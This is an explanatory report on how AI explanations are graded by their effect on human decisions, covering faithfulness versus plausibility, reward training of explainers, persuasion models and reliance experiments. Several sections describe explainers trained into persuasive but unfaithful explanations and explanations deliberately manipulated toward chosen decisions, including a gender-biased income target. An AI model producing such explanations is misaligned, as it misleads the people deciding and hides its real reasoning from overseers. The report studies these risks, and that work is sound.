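# Grading AI explanations by their effect on human decisions

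## Explanations, readers and three ways to grade them

AI systems that advise people on decisions often give reasons for their advice. A developer can train a system to write better reasons, but needs a way to measure which reasons are better. Some measures are based on whether people who read the explanation accept the advice, decide correctly or understand the explanation. If a measure rises whenever readers are convinced, training on it may produce explanations that are convincing but don't report how the system arrived at its advice. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, with experiments on human decisions and on models trained this way.

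### Solver, explainer and reader

A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray. An AI system has diagnosed pneumonia in the right lung from the same image, and the diagnosis comes with three sentences of reasons. The solver is the AI system that produces the advice, here the diagnosis. The explainer is the model that writes the reasons. The reader is the person who sees the advice or the reasons and makes the decision, here the radiologist.

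The solver and explainer may be the same model, as when a chatbot writes both a diagnosis and the reasons for it. They may also be separate models. For example, a hospital might use an image classifier that outputs only a label and a language model that turns the label into prose. A separate explainer may receive only the label, with no information about the computation behind it. Even when one model does both jobs, its stated reasons may not match its computation, because they are further text it generates and not a record of that computation.

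In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other radiologists saw output from GPT-4, which both solved the cases and explained its answers, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five candidate diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step rationale for a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in and recorded the correctness of the diagnosis and the explanation separately.

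### Three things "accurate" can mean

People who call an AI explanation accurate can mean any of three things, which need to be tracked separately. They may mean that the advice is correct, for example that the patient does have pneumonia. They may mean that the statements in the explanation are true, for example that the scan shows a cloudy patch where the text says there is one. Or they may mean that the explanation is faithful, which means it reports the factors that actually produced the solver's advice.

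*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "decision accuracy", whether the system's judgment is right, from "explanation accuracy", whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgment. The truth of the explanation's individual statements should be graded separately from both, because a remark about a scan can be true even if it played no part in the diagnosis.

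Take a patient who has pneumonia in the right lung, and imagine three different solvers.

- Only the advice is correct. The solver reports pneumonia because the referral note mentions fever and a cough. The explanation describes a cloudy patch in the left lung, which is clear, and the image did no work in producing the answer.
- Only the statements are true. The solver reports healthy lungs because the patient is 25 and few young patients in its training data were ill. The explanation points out that the heart is of normal size and that there is no fluid around the lungs. Both remarks are right, and neither had any effect on the advice.
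- Only faithfulness holds. The solver reports a collapsed lung, and the explanation cites a line down the right side of the chest as the lung's edge. The line is a fold of skin. The advice is wrong and the statement is false, but that line really is what produced the advice.

The faithful explanation helps the radiologist most. She can look at the line, recognise it as a skin fold and reject the advice. The correct remarks about the heart don't help her catch the error.

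Medical image models provide real examples. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), which includes a manual audit of model-written explanations, reports correct answers with justifications that describe features absent from the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes models that answer questions about an image they never received; the answer can be correct and the description of the image detailed and coherent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers compared answers across different image contents and found many responses that made specific visual claims even though the answer did not change with the image. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) reports cases in which models given a photograph and a second kind of medical image invented findings in the photograph. That benchmark did not measure the effect on anyone's decision, so harm to a reader is an inference in this case.

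### Faithful and plausible explanations

A reader usually cannot tell from the text alone which of these situations she is in. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out a distinction that much later work relies on, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce what a person would have said, but nothing in its training ties the text to the solver's computation. They worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be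 the worst case there.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how such an explanation could arise without anyone intending it. They imagine a system that labels film reviews positive or negative and highlights words to explain its decision. One reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system labels the review negative because of the word "Iran"; replacing it with "Hawaii" turns the label positive. But the part of the system that picks the highlights has learned from human examples, and people avoid giving a country's name as their reason for disliking something, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The reader sees what looks like a harmless misreading of one word and has no sign of the system's prejudice against Iran.

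The same paper defines an explanation as plausible, or persuasive, if it is convincing about the model's prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is right or the explanation is faithful. In experiments on decisions, it helps to measure persuasiveness by how much an explanation raises acceptance of the model's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. An explanation can read well without raising acceptance.

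A plausible explanation can also be faithful, and a faithful explanation should convince readers when the solver's grounds were good. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which a system highlights parts of a text as the grounds for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have no connection with how the system reached its decision, yet readers would do better with them because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better human performance is no evidence of faithfulness. Still, somebody who cares only about good decisions might be quite happy with the system.

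Readers want explanations for different reasons. In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists most often wanted explanations so that they could use the model with confidence and trust. Many also wanted to understand and validate the features that determine the output. A merely plausible explanation can satisfy the wish for confidence, but validating the features requires a faithful one.

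Jacovi and Goldberg point out that when readers judge an explanation's faithfulness, their verdicts measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility and the graded view.

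### How a reward trains a writer

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and randomly picking one according to those probabilities. The same case and instructions therefore yield different explanations on different tries, and training on a reward uses this variation.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an explainer that helps people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a short text. For each text, the explainer produces eight explanations, and a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward. The training program then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there were only four explanations, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean would be 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the adjusted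 scores would be +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program would change the model's internal parameters to make wording like that of the top explanation more likely and wording like that of the bottom one less likely, while the middle two would have no effect.

Without a constraint, this process can lead a model to produce strange text that happens to score well. Shu and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from the copy's. They also subtract a small amount for length. The first penalty limits how much the model changes, but the reward still determines which changes it learns, and nothing in the program checks why an explanation scored well.

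Scoring by live readers would be slow, because eight explanations for each of about 1,130 training texts, in three passes, comes to about 27,000 explanations. The usual substitute is a response model, which is trained to predict what readers will decide after seeing a given explanation. Shu and colleagues built theirs from 21,263 decisions by 2,452 volunteers, each about one text shown with one explanation. Given a text and a new explanation, it predicts the share of people who would answer "AI". A reward model, another substitute, imitates human judgments of quality, such as which of two explanations people prefer, and its output serves directly as the reward.

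### Agreement, accuracy and comprehension

With this machinery in place, the developer still has to choose what counts as a good outcome for the reader.

An agreement grade rewards the explainer when the reader chooses what the solver advised, or another decision fixed in advance. Grading requires a record of the advice or target and of what readers choose, but not the correct answer. According to Shu and colleagues, earlier work by Fukuchi and Yamada took this approach, using a model of the user to select the explanations that would bring the user's decision closest to the AI's output.

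Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give the general form. Their response model predicts a person's decision from the features of a case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation. They then choose a target decision and search for the explanation that makes it most likely. The explanations are lists of numbers showing how much each feature counted towards the recommendation. Li and Yin adjust those numbers directly instead of training a model to write text, but the objective is still an agreement grade. The target can be any decision, and in a task where people guessed incomes, Li and Yin set it to "above $50,000" for every man and "not above" for every woman. They restricted the content only by requiring that the altered numbers, added up, still point towards the AI's recommendation.

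An accuracy grade rewards the explainer when the reader chooses the correct answer. It needs a known correct answer for every training case, which for the X-ray might mean a later laboratory result. Shu and colleagues collected Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had a language model write an AI counterpart to each, so they knew the origin of every text. If q is the predicted chance that a reader picks the right label, the reward is 1 + ln q, with a floor at −5. An explanation with q = 0.9 gets about 0.89, one with q = 0.5 gets 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 gets −1.30. The reward therefore falls much more when an explanation misleads most readers than it rises when an explanation convinces the last few. Their explainer writes hints that begin "Look for" and never states a verdict, so readers have to examine the text themselves.

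A comprehension grade rewards the explainer when the reader understands the case or the solver. The developer can measure this with a rating, which needs only the reader's opinion that the explanation was clear or satisfying, or with a test, which needs questions and an answer key. Phillips and colleagues list two kinds of test aimed at the solver. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the system's output for a given input, such as what the solver will report for a new X-ray. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input and its output, then predicts what the output would be if the input changed in a specific way, such as if the cloudy patch were gone. The developer gets the answer key for both by running the solver, and needs a correct diagnosis only for questions about the case itself, such as which lung is affected.

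The grades overlap somewhat. Phillips and colleagues also count people's accuracy on a task among the measures of whether an explanation is meaningful to them, which would make the accuracy grade a kind of comprehension test. It is safer to grade accuracy and comprehension separately, because an explanation's confident tone may lead a radiologist to pick the right diagnosis without being able to say what in the image supports it.

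Each of these grades depends on a real or simulated reader, but the training procedure does not. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use the same group-comparison method with a reward computed from the model's own behaviour. They insert a word or phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation exactly when it changed the answer. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but when the word "secretly" is added, it answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation of the new answer earns the reward if it mentions the secrecy, regardless of what a reader thinks of it.

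## What each grade pays for

The case against training explainers on readers' reactions rests on four premises:

1. Some features of explanations raise acceptance of the advice whether or not the advice is right. A confident tone may be one of them.
2. The grade rises when acceptance rises across the board.
3. Training finds such features more easily than it finds features that raise discernment (the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice).
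4. Nothing in the grade penalises such features.

If all four hold, training produces an explainer that persuades readers without helping them notice mistakes. Faithful explanations can persuade people too, so we can conclude that its explanations will also be unfaithful only if we assume that some less faithful wording would persuade more readers and that training can find it. This is most likely when the solver's real reasons look bad. In Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example, a reader who learned that the word "Iran" had produced the negative label would reject the label at once.

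### Early statements of the argument

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) divides explanations of a model into descriptive and persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that match to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or habits of thought. Suppose the decision tree that most closely matches a model is 40 levels deep. Cutting it to 10 levels so that a person can follow it makes it persuasive in Herman's sense, even though nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Herman's category is therefore wider than persuasiveness measured by acceptance.

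Herman worried that testing explanations on people could reward unfaithful ones. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then beyond some point the test will favour less faithful explanations that fit them. Herman also gave an early version of the third premise. Researchers publish the explanation methods that score best with users, and others copy them, so the field gradually adopts methods that suit human psychology without anyone knowing which trait earned the scores. Training on a reward automates the same kind of selection. Herman presented all of this as a hypothesis, without an experiment.

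*Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats the same property as a virtue, listing "persuasibility" among the qualities to evaluate. Its suggested measures include user satisfaction, user trust and the joint performance of human and machine. *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations for image classifiers, later gave the first premise some support. Its participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

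### The value of a rise in acceptance

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Take a task with two options, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Let p be the share of cases in which the solver's advice is right. Readers accept a share h of the right advice and a share f of the wrong advice. A reader who refuses the advice picks the other option, so refusing wrong advice always leads to the correct answer. Then:

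Agreement = ph + (1 − p)f

Accuracy = ph + (1 − p)(1 − f)

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) start from the same identity for accuracy, in which correct decisions are the sum of right advice accepted and wrong advice refused. They warn that an explanation can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more of the advice. The rest of the calculation, which works out the size of that effect, is this report's own arithmetic and not a published result.

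An explanation might blindly push people toward following the advice, which raises both h and f by an amount d, or it might improve their discernment, which raises h by d and lowers f by d. The blind push gains pd in accuracy on the cases with right advice and loses (1 − p)d on the cases with wrong advice, for a net change of (2p − 1)d.

| Change | Gain in agreement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
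| Blind push | d | (2p − 1)d |
| Better discernment | (2p − 1)d | d |

Suppose the solver is right in 90% of cases, and readers accept 80% of its right advice (h) and 50% of its wrong advice (f). They decide correctly in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 of cases. A blind push that raises both h and f by 0.1 lifts accuracy to 0.85, while better discernment, which raises h and lowers f by 0.1 each, lifts it to 0.87. Full deference, where readers accept everything, gives 0.90. The next table repeats the calculation for solvers that are right in 60% and 40% of cases, with the same starting h and f.

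| | Agreement, p = 0.9 | Accuracy, p = 0.9 | Agreement, p = 0.6 | Accuracy, p = 0.6 | Agreement, p = 0.4 | Accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Blind push of 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Better discernment by 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Full deference | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

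(Agreement and accuracy coincide at the starting point only because f is exactly one half.)

The second premise is true for an agreement grade however good or bad the solver is. A blind push always raises that grade by the full d, and better discernment lowers it when the solver is usually wrong. For an accuracy grade, the premise depends on the solver. A blind push raises the grade four fifths as much as better discernment does when p is 0.9 and one fifth as much when p is 0.6, but lowers it when p is 0.4. An accuracy grade therefore behaves more like an agreement grade as the solver improves.

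At the starting point with p = 0.9, readers lose 0.18 in accuracy by refusing right advice and only 0.05 by accepting wrong advice. An explainer that taught them to catch every error, and changed nothing else, would therefore add only 0.05. More generally, any feature that raises h will raise accuracy unless it raises f by at least p/(1 − p) times as much, which is nine times at p = 0.9.

However, people who always defer to an AI can only be as accurate as it is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right 66.7% of the time. If people follow two thirds of its recommendations, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which ones they reject. As they follow more, their accuracy converges on the AI's. Because users can still do well by accepting everything an accurate system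 suggests, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes this compliance from appropriate reliance.

The scoring rule matters too. The formulas above assume a reward equal to q, the share of readers who decide correctly. Shu and colleagues' reward was 1 + ln q, with a floor at −5. If every case with right advice has the same h and every case with wrong advice the same f, then under that rule, for the solver with p = 0.9, the starting point scores 0.73, the blind push 0.81 and better discernment 0.85. Full deference scores only 0.40, because all readers are wrong on a tenth of the cases and each of those cases scores −5. A rule like this still rewards a modest push but discourages full deference.

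### More than two options

A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Let r be the chance that a reader who rejects wrong advice then picks the correct answer. Accuracy becomes ph + (1 − p)(1 − f)r, and a blind push of size d changes accuracy by (p − (1 − p)r)d.

With two options, r is 1 and the earlier result returns. With many options, r may be lower, which makes a blind push toward acceptance better for accuracy. Suppose a solver is right in 40% of cases, and readers who refuse its wrong advice find the correct answer a quarter of the time (r = 0.25). A blind push of 0.1 then raises accuracy by 0.025, whereas in the two-option task it lowered accuracy by 0.02. The break-even point is p = r/(1 + r), or 0.2 in this example. So on a hard task with many possible answers, an accuracy grade can reward blind acceptance of a solver that is wrong most of the time,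 because readers who refused its wrong answers would probably have chosen other wrong ones.

### When more acceptance is an improvement

The blind push, which has so far looked like a defect of the grade, can help people make better decisions. If a solver is right nine times in ten and a radiologist can't spot its errors, she should follow it every time. If she rejects a fifth of its correct diagnoses, she is making avoidable mistakes, and pushing her to accept more of its diagnoses helps her patients.

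Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this benefit from better judgment in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but in the best cases. The gap between the two is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. The researchers count only cases in which the person's own answer would have differed from the AI's, and they express losses as a share of the possible gain from combining the person and the AI.

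A simplified version can be applied to the worked example with p = 0.9. It covers all cases and compares readers with someone who could recognise every error. Readers at first accept 77% of the advice. If they chose perfectly which 77% to accept, they would be correct in 87% of cases, so their total shortfall of 0.23 consists of 0.13 reliance loss and 0.10 discrimination loss. The blind push cuts reliance loss to 0.03 but raises discrimination loss to 0.12. Better discernment cuts reliance loss to 0.05 and discrimination loss to 0.08. The resulting accuracies, 0.85 and 0.87, barely reflect this difference.

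Reliance loss also has a simpler remedy. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge how often an AI is right may only need to see its accuracy on test cases. One honest sentence about the solver's record could do everything a blind push does, and someone can update that sentence when the solver moves to a hospital where it performs worse. An explainer trained at p = 0.9 will keep pushing at p = 0.4, where each push reduces accuracy.

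### What training finds, and what the grade penalises

The third premise concerns the explainer and its training cases as much as the grade. The training program compares several explanations of the same case. Suppose the advice is right in nine of ten cases, the explainer writes one confident and one hesitant version for each, and confidence makes people more likely to accept the advice. Under an accuracy grade, the confident version wins nine comparisons and loses one. Dividing by each group's standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, however narrow the margin. If the explainer can't tell the cases apart, it can only learn one tone for all ten, and the confident tone scores far higher overall. Under an agreement grade, the confident version wins all ten comparisons.

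A better policy under the accuracy grade would be to sound confident about right advice and hesitant about wrong advice, but the explainer would have to detect the solver's errors at least some of the time. An explanation can also produce discernment by giving the reader something to check, like the line on the chest X-ray that the radiologist recognises as a skin fold. The explainer only has to identify the line as something the solver relied on, not as a fold. How easily training finds this kind of explanation depends on whether readers (or the response model standing in for them) actually check, which can't be determined by arithmetic.

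The fourth premise is true of an agreement grade but only partly true of an accuracy grade, which subtracts 1 − p for each unit of increase in f. This penalty outweighs the gain from a blind push when the solver is weak, and is small but nonzero when the solver is strong. Neither grade contains a term for faithfulness, so an invented reason and a true one receive the same reward if readers respond to them in the same way.

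These formulas don't cover comprehension grades, because those scores don't depend on which decision the reader makes. A blind push would raise a clarity rating if readers who feel convinced also rate the explanation as clearer. It would raise a comprehension test score only if the convincing wording also helped readers answer the questions.

### A rational reader

Would a sensible reader fall for a blind push? Economists have studied a reader who knows that the other side wants her to say yes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly. The judge knows what he chose to investigate.

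Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result. The judge therefore puts the chance of guilt after that result at one half, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

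In the terms above, a solver that always advises conviction has p = 0.3, and the prosecutor's investigation gives h = 1 and f = 3/7.

| Investigation | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fully revealing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0.6 | 0.7 |

An agreement grade ranks the slanted investigation first, and an accuracy grade ranks the revealing one first. The first premise holds in a limited form, because the judge's acceptance of wrong advice does rise, from zero to three sevenths. But her acceptance of right advice has to rise by more, or she would do better to ignore the prosecutor. She ends up correct in 70% of cases, the same as if she had ignored him. A rational reader never does worse than she would by ignoring the advice, so an attempt to raise her acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount would fail whenever p is below one half.

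The result changes when the solver is usually right. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor gains from persuasion only if the judge would not convict by default, meaning the prior probability of guilt is below 0.5. A rational reader who knows only that p is 0.9 already accepts every answer, so an agreement grade is at its maximum before the explainer writes anything. An explanation that exposed an error would lower the grade, so explanations that don't change the reader's decisions score higher.

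All this depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor's investigation works. The authors defend that assumption for settings such as registered clinical trials, whose design is public before the results come in. A radiologist would need to know how often the explainer writes the same sort of text about wrong diagnoses. She might learn this from long experience with quick feedback, but a developer who trains an explainer doesn't automatically tell her.

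The prosecutor also supplies new information, which many AI explanations don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from the features of the case and the solver's prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reader who already sees both. Such a reader knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related, so she already has any information the explanation could contain. If people see both and such an explanation still changes their decisions, it does so because they fall short of this ideal. It may help a tired radiologist use a detail she had overlooked, or its confident tone may sway her.

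The paper's conclusion favours the accuracy grade. It values explanations to the extent that they improve decisions on a specified task, and it criticises the habit of judging them by properties only weakly tied to their purpose, including faithfulness. It also asks researchers to work out beforehand how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the available information, so that they can compare any observed improvement with that possible gain.

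### A reader who takes the best-fitting account

If a reader already has the facts, a persuader can only change how she interprets them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a reader who chooses between accounts of the facts and adopts whichever makes them most probable, given what she believed beforehand.

Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The true account is that every startup has the same chance of success. An investor who uses this account, and who initially considers every possible value of that chance equally likely, predicts that the sixth startup will succeed with probability 57%. Someone who wants her money tells her that this time is different and only the last three startups count, which would raise her prediction to 80%. She compares the accounts by how probable each makes the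 entrepreneur's record. The probability is 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the false one, because treating the failures and successes separately makes both runs less surprising. She therefore adopts the false account.

This reader is much easier to mislead than the judge. She doesn't discount an account because it comes from an interested party or because he chose it after seeing the record, and she never thinks of rival accounts herself. The paper reports that its main results broadly hold when some of these assumptions are relaxed, for instance when she is more sceptical of biased sources. Unlike the judge, she can end up worse off on average than if nobody had tried to persuade her. But she can also end up better off if she had no idea how to read the facts, like a patient who needs a doctor to interpret a test result.

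An explainer that sees the scan and the diagnosis before it writes is in a similar position to the entrepreneur's promoter. Its training favours whatever account readers adopt, and when the diagnosis is wrong, that may be one invented to fit the visible features of the scan. The first premise is therefore more plausible for this reader, but she also has limits, because the more an account changes her beliefs, the less well it can fit the facts.

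Schwartzstein and Sunderam show this with Pat, who believes that 20% of managed funds are good and will invest in one if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. He also believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. When he learns that a particular fund had high returns, he thinks it is 43% likely to be good, so he doesn't invest. If a broker tells him that only good funds have high returns, he rejects the claim because high returns would then be only 20% likely, compared with 35% under his own account. The broker can succeed with a milder story, in which all good funds and just under 20% of bad ones had high returns. This story fits the high returns as well as Pat's account does, and it raises his estimate to 57%. If Pat had initially believed that only 10% of funds were good, no story would have persuaded him to invest.

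The ceiling in these examples is the reader's prior belief divided by the probability her own account gives to the facts. For Pat it is 0.20/0.35, or 57%. A radiologist is hard to persuade of a diagnosis if she finds it far-fetched and can easily explain the scan without it. She is easier to persuade if the scan puzzles her, and easier still if the evidence is open to several readings. Evidence with only one possible reading makes her harder to persuade.

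Giving the reader the true account as well may not protect her, since the investor had both accounts and still chose the false one. According to the paper, competition among persuaders pushes them towards accounts that make the facts look inevitable in hindsight. Readers who accept such an account learn little from the facts, so they stay close to what they believed before.

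## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

The first premise in the case against training on readers' reactions is that some features of explanations raise acceptance of advice whether or not the advice is right. Theory can't settle this because it depends on how readers reason, but experiments can settle it for particular tasks. The most informative experiments show people the same advice with and without an explanation, and report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. If both rates rise equally, the explanation makes people more likely to accept advice without helping them tell whether it is right.

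### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Many early studies found that people decided better when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such results and concluded that the AI would have done better alone in every case. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Because the AI was so much more accurate than its users, getting them to follow its advice more often would have raised their score even if they couldn't tell when it was right.

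Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an ordinary person. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and another did the same for 50 book reviews. The AI classified 84% of the reviews in each set correctly. A third group answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, on which the AI scored 65%. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and they earned money for each correct answer. On the reviews they also earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

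Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw highlights on the words in the review that counted most towards the AI's answer. A third group saw highlights for both the AI's answer and the opposite one. In an "adaptive" version, highlights for the opposite answer appeared only when the AI's confidence was low.

No automated method produced usable written arguments for the LSAT questions, so the researchers condensed a study guide's explanations for the correct answers and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length. When the AI chose a wrong answer, readers saw a person's argument for it, which was not based on how the AI had reached that answer.

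On beer reviews, people working alone scored 0.82 and the AI scored 0.84. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 0.89. Those who also saw highlights supporting its answer scored 0.88, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show these opposite effects. The beer review results suggest that explanations made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was right 84% of the time, so if acceptance of right advice rose at all and overall accuracy didn't, acceptance of wrong advice must have risen more than five times as much. But this inference relies on small differences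 that may be due to chance, and the AI was wrong on only eight reviews.

When the AI was wrong about book reviews, by contrast, people who saw its highlights were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. To find out why, Bansal and colleagues looked at how people without AI help had judged the same reviews, and found that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people got right. The book-review participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. They were also the most likely to report ignoring it.

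This exception rules out a simple version of the first premise, in which a given type of explanation always pulls readers towards the advice. The same method produced the highlights in both review tasks, yet readers accepted wrong advice more often in one and less often in the other. The tasks may have differed in whether readers already had good grounds for disagreeing. That would fit Schwartzstein and Sunderam's account of persuasion, in which a reader is harder to persuade when she can easily explain the facts herself. But the book-review result also depends on just eight mistakes, so a 5% improvement comes to less than half a review per person, and a different eight mistakes might have produced a different result.

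Making people warier of the AI isn't enough to improve their decisions. The adaptive explanations reduced agreement with the AI when its confidence was low, but overall accuracy didn't improve. Of the 25 reviews in each set that fell below the confidence threshold, the AI was right about 18 and wrong about seven. A reader who became equally sceptical of all 25 would reject more right advice than wrong.

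### Answers from a language model

Highlighting words is an older way to explain an answer; language models usually give supporting details, which may or may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such details on 308 people. The researchers took two-option questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

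Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers generated these by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend and asking why it was correct, so right and wrong answers got the same kind of explanation. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations. The table shows the share of answers participants accepted. The paper doesn't report discernment, so the last column is calculated from the other two.

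| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 21.8% without an explanation to 17.2% with one, which supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion that explanations increase overreliance. But acceptance rose by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, so discernment improved by 6.4 points, although it stayed negative. The paper reports no significant difference between the two rises, so the data are compatible with either an equal increase in acceptance of both kinds of answer or a modest gain in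 discernment.

The starting point is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Many participants instinctively favoured the wrong answers before seeing anything from Theta, which left fewer people for an explanation to mislead.

Links to sources had a much clearer benefit. When answers came without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and this difference was statistically significant. Participants opened a link only about 28% of the time, so either many of those who checked changed their minds, or the links also affected people who never opened them, or both. Forty-five participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when a source contradicted it, while others said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real and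 relevant pages, but invented sources could make an answer seem more credible without helping people catch its errors.

When sources were already present, adding an explanation lowered discernment slightly, from 5.2 to 3.0 points. The same explanation may therefore help readers a little when they have nothing else to go on but hinder them when they have better information, such as sources, though a difference this small could also be chance.

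Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a useful warning. However, the evidence comes from only three questions, and the researchers hadn't planned which explanations would contain a contradiction. If an explainer learned to remove contradictions without correcting the answers, people would lose this warning.

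### Plausible and persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the wording was, which neither of the other two experiments did. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, alone or with a prose explanation. The researchers had asked the model for neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

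The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the wording became more persuasive, but it stayed about the same in every condition. People did follow the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had a smaller one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put readers off. Asking a model to be persuasive evidently doesn't reliably make it so, whereas training keeps whatever wording works.

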